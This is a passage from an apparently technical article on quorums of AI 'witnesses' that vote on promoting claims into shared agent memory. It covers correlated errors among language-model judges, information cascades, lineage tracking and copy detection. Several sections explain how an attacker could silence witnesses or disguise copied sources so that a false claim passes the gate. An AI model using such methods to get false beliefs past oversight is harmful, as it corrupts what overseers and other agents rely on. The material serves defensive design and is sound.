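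These protocols also have witnesses vote separately and leave the counting to ordinary software, which is easier than having agents reach agreement among themselves. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to settle on a single number by exchanging proposals, and a run ended only when two-thirds of all members voted to stop. No agent had a stake in which number was chosen. Even with no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen, and most failures were timeouts. Both models were small, and the larger succeeded in 67.4% of its runs against 15.8% for the smaller, so stronger models may do better.

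### Choosing a voting rule

Majority, supermajority and unanimity differ only in how many approvals they require. Other rules also depend on who approves. Suppose one of the five witnesses is a payments specialist who approves 95% of true notes and only 5% of false ones. The table shows what happens when the specialist has either two votes or a veto and the other four witnesses keep their earlier error rates.

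| Rule | Example | False notes promoted | True notes promoted | Effect of an abstention or missing vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3 of 5 equal witnesses | 5.8% | 99.1% | Up to two can be missing, but every remaining witness may then have to approve |
| Supermajority | 4 of 5 equal witnesses | 0.7% | 91.9% | One missing vote means that the other four must all approve |
| Unanimity | 5 of 5 equal witnesses | 0.03% | 59.0% | One missing vote blocks the note |
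| Weighted votes | Specialist has 2 votes; 4 of 6 votes needed | 1.1% | 97.9% | If the specialist is missing, the other four must all approve |
| Specialist veto | 3 of 5, including the specialist | 0.9% | 94.6% | If the specialist is missing, the note waits |
| Threshold that rises with the stakes | 3, 4 or 5 of 5 equal witnesses | 5.8% to 0.03% | 99.1% to 59.0% | Missing votes matter most for the riskiest notes |

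Weighting helps because equal votes let weaker witnesses outvote a better one. A voter who is right 90% of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two others who are each right 60% of the time, because the majority is right only 79% of the time. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which covers detectors for hidden faults planted in AI models, notes that a weighted majority can give the best yes-or-no rule when competence differs. If voters are independent and equally accurate on true and false claims, the best weight is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the voter is right. A voter who is right 80% of the time should then outweigh three who are each right 60% of the time, but not four. In practice, someone has to measure these probabilities, and overestimating a bad witness's accuracy gives that witness extra power.

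A veto suits a claim that depends on one specialised fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a person's competence varies between propositions, and how successful rules tend to rely on people where they are competent. For the payment note, the specialist's veto could cover only whether the system ignores duplicate requests, and the panel would decide the rest. The veto helps only if the specialist is more accurate than an ordinary witness. If an ordinary witness had it, the gate would promote 3.6% of false notes and 89.7% of true ones, which is worse on both counts than a four-of-five rule.

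A team can raise the threshold with the stakes by comparing the harm from two errors, promoting a false note and holding back a true one. Suppose one in ten proposals is false. If the two errors are equally harmful, the team should require three approvals from equal witnesses. If promoting a false note is 100 times as harmful, the team should require four, and at 1,000 times it should require five. Beyond about 16,600 times, even five approvals are not enough, and the claim needs stronger evidence than this panel can provide. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu) adapts its quorums to risk.

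Unanimity has another weakness if voters take the rule into account. Under unanimity, a juror's vote changes the verdict only when everyone else votes to convict. A doubtful juror who considers this may conclude that so many colleagues are probably right, and vote to convict too. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that when jurors reason this way, unanimity can make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and a larger jury may convict an innocent defendant more often.

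*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six people. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence. The theory roughly predicted this, but it predicted the groups' decisions less well. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) defended the rule when mistrials and communication between jurors are taken into account. A gate can reduce the temptation to vote against one's own information by asking each witness only whether the claim is true, without revealing how many approvals the claim needs.

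Under every rule, the designer has to decide whether the gate counts approvals against the full panel or against the votes cast. Suppose two of the five witnesses do not vote. If the gate still requires three approvals, all three remaining witnesses must approve, and the gate promotes 0.8% of false notes and 72.9% of true ones. If it requires a majority of votes cast, two approvals are enough, and it promotes 10.4% of false notes and 97.2% of true ones. An attacker who can delay or silence witnesses would prefer the second rule, so requiring a fixed number of approvals is safer. Xu and colleagues set their threshold from the number of faults the system must tolerate, regardless of how many agents reply. When a round fails, their protocol records whether too few agents supported the leading verdict or too few signed it.

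Silence should never count as consent. Under an objection-only veto, a note passes unless somebody objects, so an absent specialist is treated as consenting. The gate should also distinguish an abstention from a missing vote. A witness that abstains after examining the note has found the evidence unclear, which may be a reason to look for more, whereas a missing vote may mean only that a machine was slow.

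### The assumption of independent errors

These calculations assume that witnesses err independently. Castro and Liskov make the same assumption about machines, and to make that assumption realistic, they recommend giving each machine different software, a different administrator and a different root password. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that a majority's error rate approaches zero as competent models are added if their errors are independent, but not if their errors are correlated. If a single cause decides all five votes, raising the threshold has no effect, because every rule then promotes 20% of false notes and 90% of true ones.

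## When witnesses make the same mistakes

Keeping the five witnesses apart stops them from copying one another's votes, but their errors are independent only if a mistake by one does not make a mistake by another more likely.

Error correlation measures how far two ratifiers fall short of this. Suppose they wrongly approve false notes at rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, and both approve the same false note at rate *e*₁₂. Their error correlation is

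$$r = \frac{e_{12} - e_1 e_2}{\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}}.$$

The correlation between two witnesses' errors is 0 if they are wrong together only as often as they would be by chance, and 1 if they are always wrong about the same notes. If each witness approves 20% of false notes, 4% of false notes will be approved by both when the correlation is 0, and 10.4% when it is 0.4.

### How shared votes weaken a quorum

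Suppose all five witnesses cast one common vote with probability 0.4, perhaps because they rely on the same belief from training, and otherwise vote independently. In either case, each witness approves 20% of false notes and 90% of true ones. In this invented model, the correlation between any two witnesses' votes is also 0.4.

A rule then promotes a note with probability 0.4*p* + 0.6*q*, where *p* is the probability that one witness approves it and *q* is the probability of promotion when all votes are independent. A rule that requires unanimity therefore promotes a false note with probability 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.00032, or 8.0%.

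| Approvals required | False notes promoted, independent votes | False notes promoted, some common votes | True notes promoted, independent votes | True notes promoted, some common votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 11.5% | 99.1% | 95.5% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 8.4% | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 8.0% | 59.0% | 71.4% |

Common votes double the rate of false promotions under a three-of-five rule, but multiply it by about 250 under unanimity. The increase is largest under unanimity because a false promotion used to require five separate mistakes, which was unlikely, and now one shared mistake can be enough. Neither raising the threshold nor adding witnesses who share the common vote can bring the rate below 8%. Requiring five approvals instead of four lowers it by only 0.4 percentage points and blocks about 20 percentage points more of the true notes.

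A unanimous vote is also much weaker evidence here. Five approvals multiply the odds that a note is true by about 9, compared with about 1,845 when witnesses are independent. Even two independent approvals would raise the odds more. If nine in ten proposals are false, half of the notes that pass unanimously are false, compared with 0.5% when votes are independent.

In this model, a four-to-one vote is better evidence than a unanimous one, because the dissenting vote rules out a common vote. Real panels may not behave this way, since their members can share part of an error without sharing all of it.

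### The effective number of witnesses

The effective number of witnesses is the number of fully independent witnesses that would carry as much information as the actual panel. The usual formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on survey samples. If each of *k* votes has variance σ² and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. An average of *m* independent votes has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

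$$m = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

With a correlation *r* of 0.4, five witnesses are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, ten to 2.2 and a hundred to 2.5. As the panel grows, the equivalent number approaches 1/*r*, which here is 2.5.

The effective number of witnesses describes the variance of an average. Even combined with the witnesses' average accuracy, it doesn't determine how often a panel promotes false notes. Suppose a quarter of false notes are especially misleading, and each witness, deciding independently on each note, approves 65% of those but only 5% of the rest. The witnesses still approve 20% of false notes overall, their correlation is 0.42, and the effective number is again 1.9. But a three-of-five rule now promotes 19.2% of false notes instead of 11.5%, while unanimity promotes 2.9% instead of 8.0%.

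A high effective number does not make a panel accurate either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels of models that chose the better of two responses. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had an effective number of 3.75, but their majority was right only 60.3% of the time, counting ties as wrong. Three leading commercial models had an effective number of only 1.41, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time. The effective number measures how much a panel adds to its members' accuracy, so it is useful only alongside that accuracy.

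### Why separately written programs fail together

Software engineers had the same hope for programs that designers now have for witnesses. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voting mechanism selects the majority output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) explains that cost once limited its use mainly to safety-critical systems, and that people are trying it again now that language models can write extra versions cheaply.

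The idea came from hardware, where spare parts help because physical wear makes them fail independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the same conclusion does not follow for software, which fails because of design faults.

Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 why separate teams may not be enough. In their model, each input has a difficulty, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen version of the program fails on it. The teams work independently, so for any given input their failures are independent too. If μ is the average difficulty and σ² is its variance across inputs, the probability that two versions both fail on a random input is

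$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mu^2 + \sigma^2.$$

If the witnesses' failures were independent over the whole range of inputs, the probability that both fail would be only μ². This is true only if every input is equally difficult. In the earlier example of misleading notes, the average difficulty is 0.2 and its variance is 0.0675, so two witnesses both approve 10.75% of false notes instead of 4%, even though neither has influenced the other.

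In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson used real programs to test whether separately written versions fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions from one specification, and each version went through a million tests. The versions were individually very reliable, but *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, quotes the conclusion that a model based on independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level". Knight and Leveson limited that conclusion to the problem their programmers had worked on. Some proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in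 *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating what it had done.

One experiment on one program showed that people who write separate versions of it can still make overlapping errors. Keeping AI witnesses apart therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors won't overlap, though we can't estimate from this experiment how often they will fail together.

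Testing cannot easily rule the problem out when a quorum is supposed to fail very rarely. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must be extremely reliable. The payment team would have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. To be 95% confident that requiring unanimity promotes no more than 0.03% of false notes, the team would have to test about 9,400 false notes and find that none were promoted.

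### Nine models worth about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the effective number for a panel of nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, the models read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had already answered the same question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

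Kohli tested nine models on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. On the main dataset, the average error correlation between pairs of models was 0.391, which gives the nine models an effective number of 2.18 independent votes. The effective numbers on the other two datasets were 2.35 and 2.48. On the main dataset, five models had an effective number of 1.96 on average, so adding the other four raised it by only 0.22.

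The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items in the main dataset, against 71.8% for the best single model. On the other two datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Finding the best model required the correct answers, which a team may not have in advance. Kohli tried two other counting rules, one that estimates each model's error pattern and one that gives more weight to accurate models. At best, these closed only 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy that independent votes would have given.

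All nine models gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong 9.1% of the time. If the voters had been independent, with the same average accuracy, it would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time. When exactly one model dissented, the error rate rose to 21.3%. Unlike in the common-vote model, unanimity was still better evidence than a vote with one dissent, but it was much weaker evidence than nine independent votes would have been.

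For comparison, Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels from the 100 human answers to each item. The panels' effective numbers were 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03 on the three datasets. This comparison favours the people because the correct answer was defined as their most common answer, so most of them could not be wrong about an item on which most agreed, while all nine models could. Kohli also treated the people as interchangeable, so the simulation could not detect whether two particular people had the same habits.

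#### Ambiguous items and shared difficulty

Many of the sentences were ambiguous, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. On the 51 items that all nine models got wrong, an average of 35.3% of the people had chosen the panel's answer, so some of these "errors" were reasonable minority readings.

But ambiguity does not explain the whole result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.67. Kohli also gave the models 1,000 items from RewardBench, a test with fixed answers in which a judge chooses the better of two responses. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, yet its effective number was only 1.99.

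To try to separate shared errors from shared difficulty, Kohli then grouped items by how much people disagreed about them and shuffled each model's errors within each group. This kept the models' error rates and the effect of difficulty, but broke any other connection between their errors. The average correlation dropped from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, accounts for a small part of the correlation.

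Models may still find some items hard that people find easy, and this method would count the resulting mistakes as shared error. At the payment gate, either a mistaken belief about retries or a badly worded page can let the false note through. The repair depends on the cause, since a witness with different training might avoid the mistaken belief but still misunderstand the page.

Rewording the instructions and adding randomness to the models' answers made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and reduced the effective number to 1.94. Models that share a mistaken assumption can evidently reason from it to the same wrong answer.

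### More capable models and more similar errors

Several of Kohli's models are now old, but using better ones might not reduce the number of shared errors. Two earlier studies found that better models tend to make more errors in common.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When two of the 71 models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. For the 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

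Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because a good multiple-choice question has a tempting wrong answer. But models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the analysis accounted for shared company and architecture. Two models with no publicly stated relationship, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

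Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it approved a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Their measure compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

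$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{1 - \text{expected}}.$$

Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82% of them by chance, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they agree on 91%, they are 9 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. For questions with more options, the measure counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each option.

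Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups. It rose only slightly with question difficulty, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for the scored models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions Llama had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

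Hossain and colleagues tested three newer models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on 400 pairs of responses from a later version of RewardBench. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models with the same kind of prompt. Coming from different companies gave the newer models little independence. Across all six commercial models in the study, the error correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models.

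With models this accurate, a few mistakes in the answer key can distort the result. Suppose three judges each err independently on 5% of pairs, but 3% of the reference answers are wrong. Judges who answer those pairs correctly will all be marked wrong. The three judges will appear to be 92% accurate with an error correlation of 0.33, although their real correlation is zero. Kohli avoided the later version of RewardBench because the answers in several categories came from language models.

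Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, using the small open models to decide which pairs were hard, and the correlation among the commercial models hardly changed. This is a weak control because the open models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the commercial models, so the pairs that are hard for the open models are a poor guide to where the commercial ones will fail. Three studies support the finding that capable models share more errors, but 0.56 may overstate how much the commercial models' errors overlap.

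### Why other studies find little overlap

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. Models checked whether a research report or a record of a coding agent's work met one stated requirement. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. Peng and colleagues conclude that the models fail in distinct ways and are not interchangeable.

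A low overlap can still be well above chance when errors are rare. Suppose overlap is the number of errors two models share divided by the number made by at least one of them. At roughly these models' accuracies, independent errors would overlap by about 4% on research reports and 7% on coding. The observed figures would correspond to correlations of about 0.23 and 0.25, making the three models equivalent to about two independent witnesses. If overlap is instead the share of one model's errors that another repeats, the correlations would be about 0.09, and the three models would be equivalent to about 2.5 independent witnesses.

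Either way, these models look more independent than the three in Hossain and colleagues' study, and the task may explain some of the difference. Two groups of people labelled every item separately, and Peng and colleagues reviewed each disagreement and removed requirements that were ambiguous or impossible to verify. With fewer faulty labels, good models should be less likely to be wrongly marked as making the same mistakes.

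The material was also long, averaging about 7,100 tokens (short pieces of text) for a research report and 49,400 for a coding record, so one model may overlook a passage that another notices. Taking the majority of several answers from the same model improved accuracy, which shows that some of its errors were random. Most of that gain came within three to five votes, after which only the model's consistent errors remained.

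Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, also studied judgements against stated criteria, but found that the judges repeated each other's mistakes far more often. They compared three language models with two "decision models", which return probabilities for the permitted answers without writing out their reasoning. Despite this difference in design, when the decision model Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). Based on how often they gave that answer on similar items, the expected rate was 50.3%. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

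Those percentages cover only the decision models' most confident errors, so they don't estimate the overlap among all errors. The labels are also uncertain. Jev made 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, and the raters disagreed in 62 of those cases. Raters may also have followed conventions that the models weren't given. Still, combining the judges' verdicts never produced a statistically clear improvement over the most accurate single judge.

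| Study | What it counts | Result | Level for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Correlation of errors, nine models | 0.391 | 0.060 after shuffling among items of similar difficulty |
| Hossain and colleagues | Correlation of errors, three leading models | 0.56 | 0 if errors are independent |
| Kim and colleagues | Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | 60% and 42% | 33% and 13% for random wrong answers |
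| Peng and colleagues | Overlap between errors, three leading models | 16.1% and 20.6% | About 4% and 7% if errors are independent, on the first reading of "overlap" |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Repetition of another model's most confident errors | 96.0% and 86.5% | 50.3% and 47.9% from general tendencies |

The percentages in the table have different denominators. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, each would repeat about 60% of the other's errors, but the overlap, as a share of the questions at least one of them gets wrong, would be about 42%. Kim and colleagues measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. On a yes-or-no vote about the payment note, their measure would always be 100%, because two wrong witnesses must have given the same answer.

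Wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections also need to be treated separately, because only wrongful approvals let false claims through a gate. On coding tasks, Peng and colleagues found GPT-5.4 too strict and the other two models too permissive. This difference lowers the overall overlap in errors, because a wrongful rejection and a wrongful approval can't occur on the same claim. But the two permissive models might still approve the same false claims. The coding test had few false claims to test this on, because the agents had met 698 of its 843 requirements. To estimate its own risk, the payment team would need to give its witnesses notes it knows are false and count how many get enough approvals to pass.

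## When several witnesses repeat one source

Even witnesses with unrelated errors will all approve the false note if all their evidence comes from the outdated page. A shared memory can make such evidence look independent in a few steps. On Monday, an agent reads the page and shares an unverified note that failed payments can safely be retried. On Tuesday, a second agent retrieves the note while preparing a checklist for support staff and writes "if a payment fails, submit it again". A third agent finds the checklist while summarizing the payment system. It reasons that the advice only makes sense if the system ignores duplicate requests, so it adds that to the summary as a fact. When the first agent proposes its note for promotion on Thursday, the gate searches for support and finds the checklist and the summary. Different agents wrote them in different words, and neither mentions the page.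 The summary also includes a reason for the advice, which looks like confirmation.

### Why sensible observers copy

None of these agents was especially careless. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, analysed people who decide one after another and can see earlier decisions. Each person rationally takes those decisions into account, because the earlier people may have known something important. But people then copy others instead of using their own information, and the outcome for the group is inefficient. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, call this an informational cascade. It occurs when a person's best choice, after seeing what earlier people did, is to follow them regardless of his or her own information.

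Suppose witnesses vote in turn on a note that is equally likely to be true or false. Each has made a private check that is right 70% of the time, and each can see the earlier votes. The first witness votes according to its check. If the second witness's check disagrees with the first vote, the evidence is balanced, and we assume the second witness follows its own check. But if the first two votes agree, the third witness votes with them even if its own check disagrees, because two checks outweigh one. Its vote therefore reveals nothing about its check, so the fourth witness is in the same position, as is every witness after it.

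A cascade starts as soon as one side leads by two votes. It is wrong with probability 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.7²), or 15.5%, and adding witnesses does not lower that probability. A majority of 25 witnesses who could not see one another's votes would be wrong less than 2% of the time. If the first two of 25 witnesses agree in the sequential vote, the log will show 25 votes to none, even though only the first two witnesses' checks affected the result. Bikhchandani and colleagues use cascades to explain why mass behaviour can be fragile as well as uniform. In this example, one published result from a real test payment could reverse all 25 votes.

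If witnesses had to record their judgements before seeing each other's, no cascade could form among the votes. But one could already have formed in the documents they read, as it did with the checklist and the summary.

### Counting origins instead of statements

The lineage of a claim or supporting statement is the chain of sources it came from. Lineage collapse uses this chain to count origins instead of statements. In the version Li and colleagues describe, each piece of evidence is a node in a graph. The node records whether the evidence supports or contradicts the claim, its source and, where known, that source's parent. The procedure then merges nodes that share a parent or derive from one another, and counts the supporting groups that remain.

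Suppose the gate also finds a report from an engineer who once retried a failed payment and saw no double charge, because the first attempt really had failed.

| Support for the payment note | Where it came from | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated page | No earlier source on record | A |
| Proposer's note | Outdated page | A |
| Checklist | Proposer's note | A |
| Summary of the system | Checklist | A |
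| Engineer's report | The engineer's own experience | B |

The five supports count as only two independent sources. A rule requiring three would now hold the note back, but a rule requiring two would promote it. The engineer's report is independent of the page but also misleading.

The count is only as accurate as the recorded links. If the third agent had not declared that it used the checklist, its summary would have formed a third group. Li and colleagues told agents to declare any shared belief that a claim rested on. In one set of 60 scenarios, agents running on Claude Opus 5 declared a shared belief for 189 of about 500 claims, and agents running on the small model Qwen3.5-9B declared one for none of their 78. Nobody knows how many of those 78 claims rested on a shared belief. A log of what each agent retrieved would narrow the possibilities, but it would not show which entries the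 agent had restated.

### Inferring copies that nobody recorded

Without recorded links, a system has to infer copying from the content. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) compares this to a teacher looking for copying in a multiple-choice quiz. Shared wrong answers are more suspicious than shared right ones, which may only mean that both pupils studied.

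*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) turned this idea into a calculation. It compares two sources on many items, such as who wrote various books. In the basic model, an independent source is wrong on a fraction ε of items, and its errors are spread evenly over *n* possible false values. A copier copies a fraction *c* of its values. Each item changes the odds that one source copied from the other.

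| What the two sources give for an item | Factor that multiplies the odds of copying | Value if ε = 0.2, *n* = 100 and *c* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 1 − *c* + *c*/(1 − ε) | 1.2 |
| The same false value | 1 − *c* + *cn*/ε | About 400 |
| Different values | 1 − *c* | 0.2 |

The method needs the true values to find the copiers, but it has to discount the copiers to find the true values, so it alternates between the two steps. In one example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Two of the sources copy from a third, and a plain vote gets three of the five employers wrong. The method at first puts the probability of copying between the two honest sources at 87%, because they agree on three researchers. Once it has provisionally chosen the true values, the values these two share all turn out to be true, and the probability drops to 18%. The method ends up with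 four correct employers, or all five if it also gives accurate sources more weight.

The method reduces a copier's vote instead of removing it, because the copier may have found some values independently. Three sources that give the same value count as about 2.1 votes if each pair has a 40% chance of being dependent and copiers copy 80% of their values.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on book listings from 877 online bookstores. A plain vote found the correct authors for 71 of 100 randomly chosen books. Copy detection raised this to 83, and the full version, which also uses each store's accuracy and the similarity between author lists, reached 89.

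#### Where the inference fails

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that the principle stops working when sources copy from a good source, because they then have few mistakes in common. The method can also mistake independent sources for copiers, because, as Berti-Equille and colleagues warn, two accurate sources can agree on nearly everything without copying. With the values in the table and a 20% prior probability of copying, two sources that share 20 true values and never differ would have a 91% probability of copying. Setting both sources' accuracy to 99% would lower that to 23%. Copying can also go undetected when a source copies only some of its data, or copies it late.

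Outdated information causes a further problem, because old values are more common than other false ones. Two engineers who remember the earlier payment system could give the same outdated answer without having spoken to each other. Dong and colleagues extend their model to allow for common false values, but someone still has to estimate how common they are.

The method also needs many items to compare, and a vote on the payment note provides few. Dong and colleagues found that its results became less accurate and less stable with fewer items. The basic model assumes more than one possible false value, but a yes-or-no vote has only one. Setting *n* to 1 in the formula reduces the factor for a shared error from 400 to about 4. Even 4 may be too high for language models, which often make the same mistakes without copying.

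An attacker can disguise copying. Dong and colleagues simulated groups that tried to get one false value accepted against 25 other sources. When the members copied all their other values from one source, even 1,000 of them failed. When they copied only half and chose the rest at random, they looked independent, and six were enough. Four were enough if they copied 80% of their values from a source that got everything else right.

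### Sending dependent claims to people

Agent systems can record more about their sources than a bookstore's website reveals. *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) presents GovMem, a policy that uses these records to decide what enters an agent's long-term memory. GovMem groups observations that share a prompt, a tool, intermediate context or an earlier event. It also looks for counterevidence and checks whether a claim is broader than its evidence, then promotes the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person.

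Qi and colleagues define the false promotion rate as the share of promoted claims that were not safe to promote. On synthetic records, a policy that relied on repetition had a rate of 59.7%, compared with 4.0% for GovMem. GovMem still promoted 96% of the good claims and sent 15% of all claims to review. But Qi and colleagues generated the records with the kinds of dependence that GovMem looks for, so this test shows only that the mechanism works when the necessary information is available.

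The next test used 120 claims drawn from 79 records of agents' work and from the project's own reports. People had labelled each claim, marking 67 as safe to promote.

| Policy | Claims promoted | Wrongly promoted | Good claims promoted, out of 67 | Sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 120 | 53 (44.2%) | 67 | 0 |
| Sources and scope | 105 | 39 (37.1%) | 66 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72 | 7 (9.7%) | 65 | 45 |
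| Review all correlated evidence | 61 | 2 (3.3%) | 59 | 59 |
| GovMem | 31 | 1 (3.2%) | 30 | 83 |

GovMem had a false promotion rate of 3.2%, compared with 37.1% for a policy that checked sources and scope, but it sent 69% of the claims to people for review. A simpler rule did nearly as well. It sent people every claim whose evidence was not independent and applied the sources-and-scope policy to the rest. It made two false promotions, compared with one for GovMem, but it promoted almost twice as many good claims and left people with 24 fewer to review. Both results depend on very few errors. On the 35 claims that Qi and colleagues set aside for a final test, GovMem's false promotion rate was 11.1%, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 37.5%.

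Qi and colleagues also tested GovMem on records from two outside coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. In pilots with partly automatic labels, its way of grouping evidence led to no false promotions. They then chose 133 claims for a harder test. Two people labelled every claim and resolved their disagreements. The claims included 72 that the policy had promoted but an earlier check had found suspicious, and 11 that had passed a separate verification check. The reviewers found none safe to promote automatically. They rejected 114, including all 11 that had passed verification, and marked the other 19 as needing further review.

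Since Qi and colleagues selected these claims partly because they looked doubtful, the result does not mean that coding agents never produce a claim worth keeping. The two reviewers initially agreed on only 59% of the labels, although they never both wanted to promote the same claim. Many of the rejected claims also had problems other than copying, which counting independent sources would not fix. Some treated standard test output as proof, and others were file listings or an agent's account of its own debugging.

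### Six agents and a shared store

Qi and colleagues had prepared a test of whether false memories mislead later agents, but had not run it. Li and colleagues measured this in the six-agent environment described earlier, their Correlated Promotion Benchmark (September 2026). The agents work for six rounds in a fictional setting. They receive documents, such as conflicting reports about who heads a county board, read the shared store and propose claims. A separate reader, running on the same model as the agents, then answers a question using only the store. Li and colleagues wrote the documents, so they know which ones are copies.

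They ran 100 scenarios with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. They compared eight policies, including one that promoted nothing. The table shows the range across the four models for the main policies. Its promotion percentages are shares of the false or true claims that each policy faced, whereas Qi and colleagues' rate is a share of the claims promoted.

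| Policy | False claims promoted | True claims promoted | Reader gives the false answer | Reader gives the true answer, where one exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Language model as judge | 32–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Independent-source vote | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |
| Source-type gate | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

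The "majority vote" counted cited documents, not agents, and one supporting document was enough to promote a claim if no visible evidence contradicted it. It often promoted false claims because their proposers cited a document that supported them. A-MemGuard, a published defence, checks whether a claim is consistent with its sources and nearby beliefs. It had the same weakness and rejected at most 18% of false claims on any model.

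The independent-source vote merged documents with nearly identical wording into groups, then required two groups to support a claim. It rejected true claims more often than false ones. It promoted nothing in the 60 basic scenarios, presumably because claims there seldom cited two sources. All its promotions came from scenarios in which one agent received two documents at once. Those included 20 with a reworded copy of a false claim and only 10 with an independent restatement of a true one, so the exact difference between the rejection rates depends partly on this mix.

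Li and colleagues also ran Dong and colleagues' copy detector and Qi and colleagues' simple review rule. On the three open models, both made the same decisions as the independent-source vote, and on Claude Opus 5 their results were similar. In this benchmark, all three rules used the same test for similar wording.

#### What a paraphrase does to the count

The independent-source vote never promoted a false claim backed by a word-for-word copy. When the copy was reworded, the vote counted it as a second source and promoted the claim in 72% of runs. Another version merged two documents if an automatic scorer found that each implied the other, which reduced the figure to 10% in tests with Qwen3.5-9B and Claude Opus 5.

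Even perfect knowledge of lineage does not keep out errors that independent documents share. Li and colleagues gave one version of the vote the true relations between documents, which no real system would have, and it refused every copy. But when a second, independent document repeated a false claim, this version promoted the claim in 19 of 20 runs, compared with 18 of 20 for true claims with the same kind of support. The engineer's report about the harmless retry would have got past it in the same way.

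#### What readers do with a false belief

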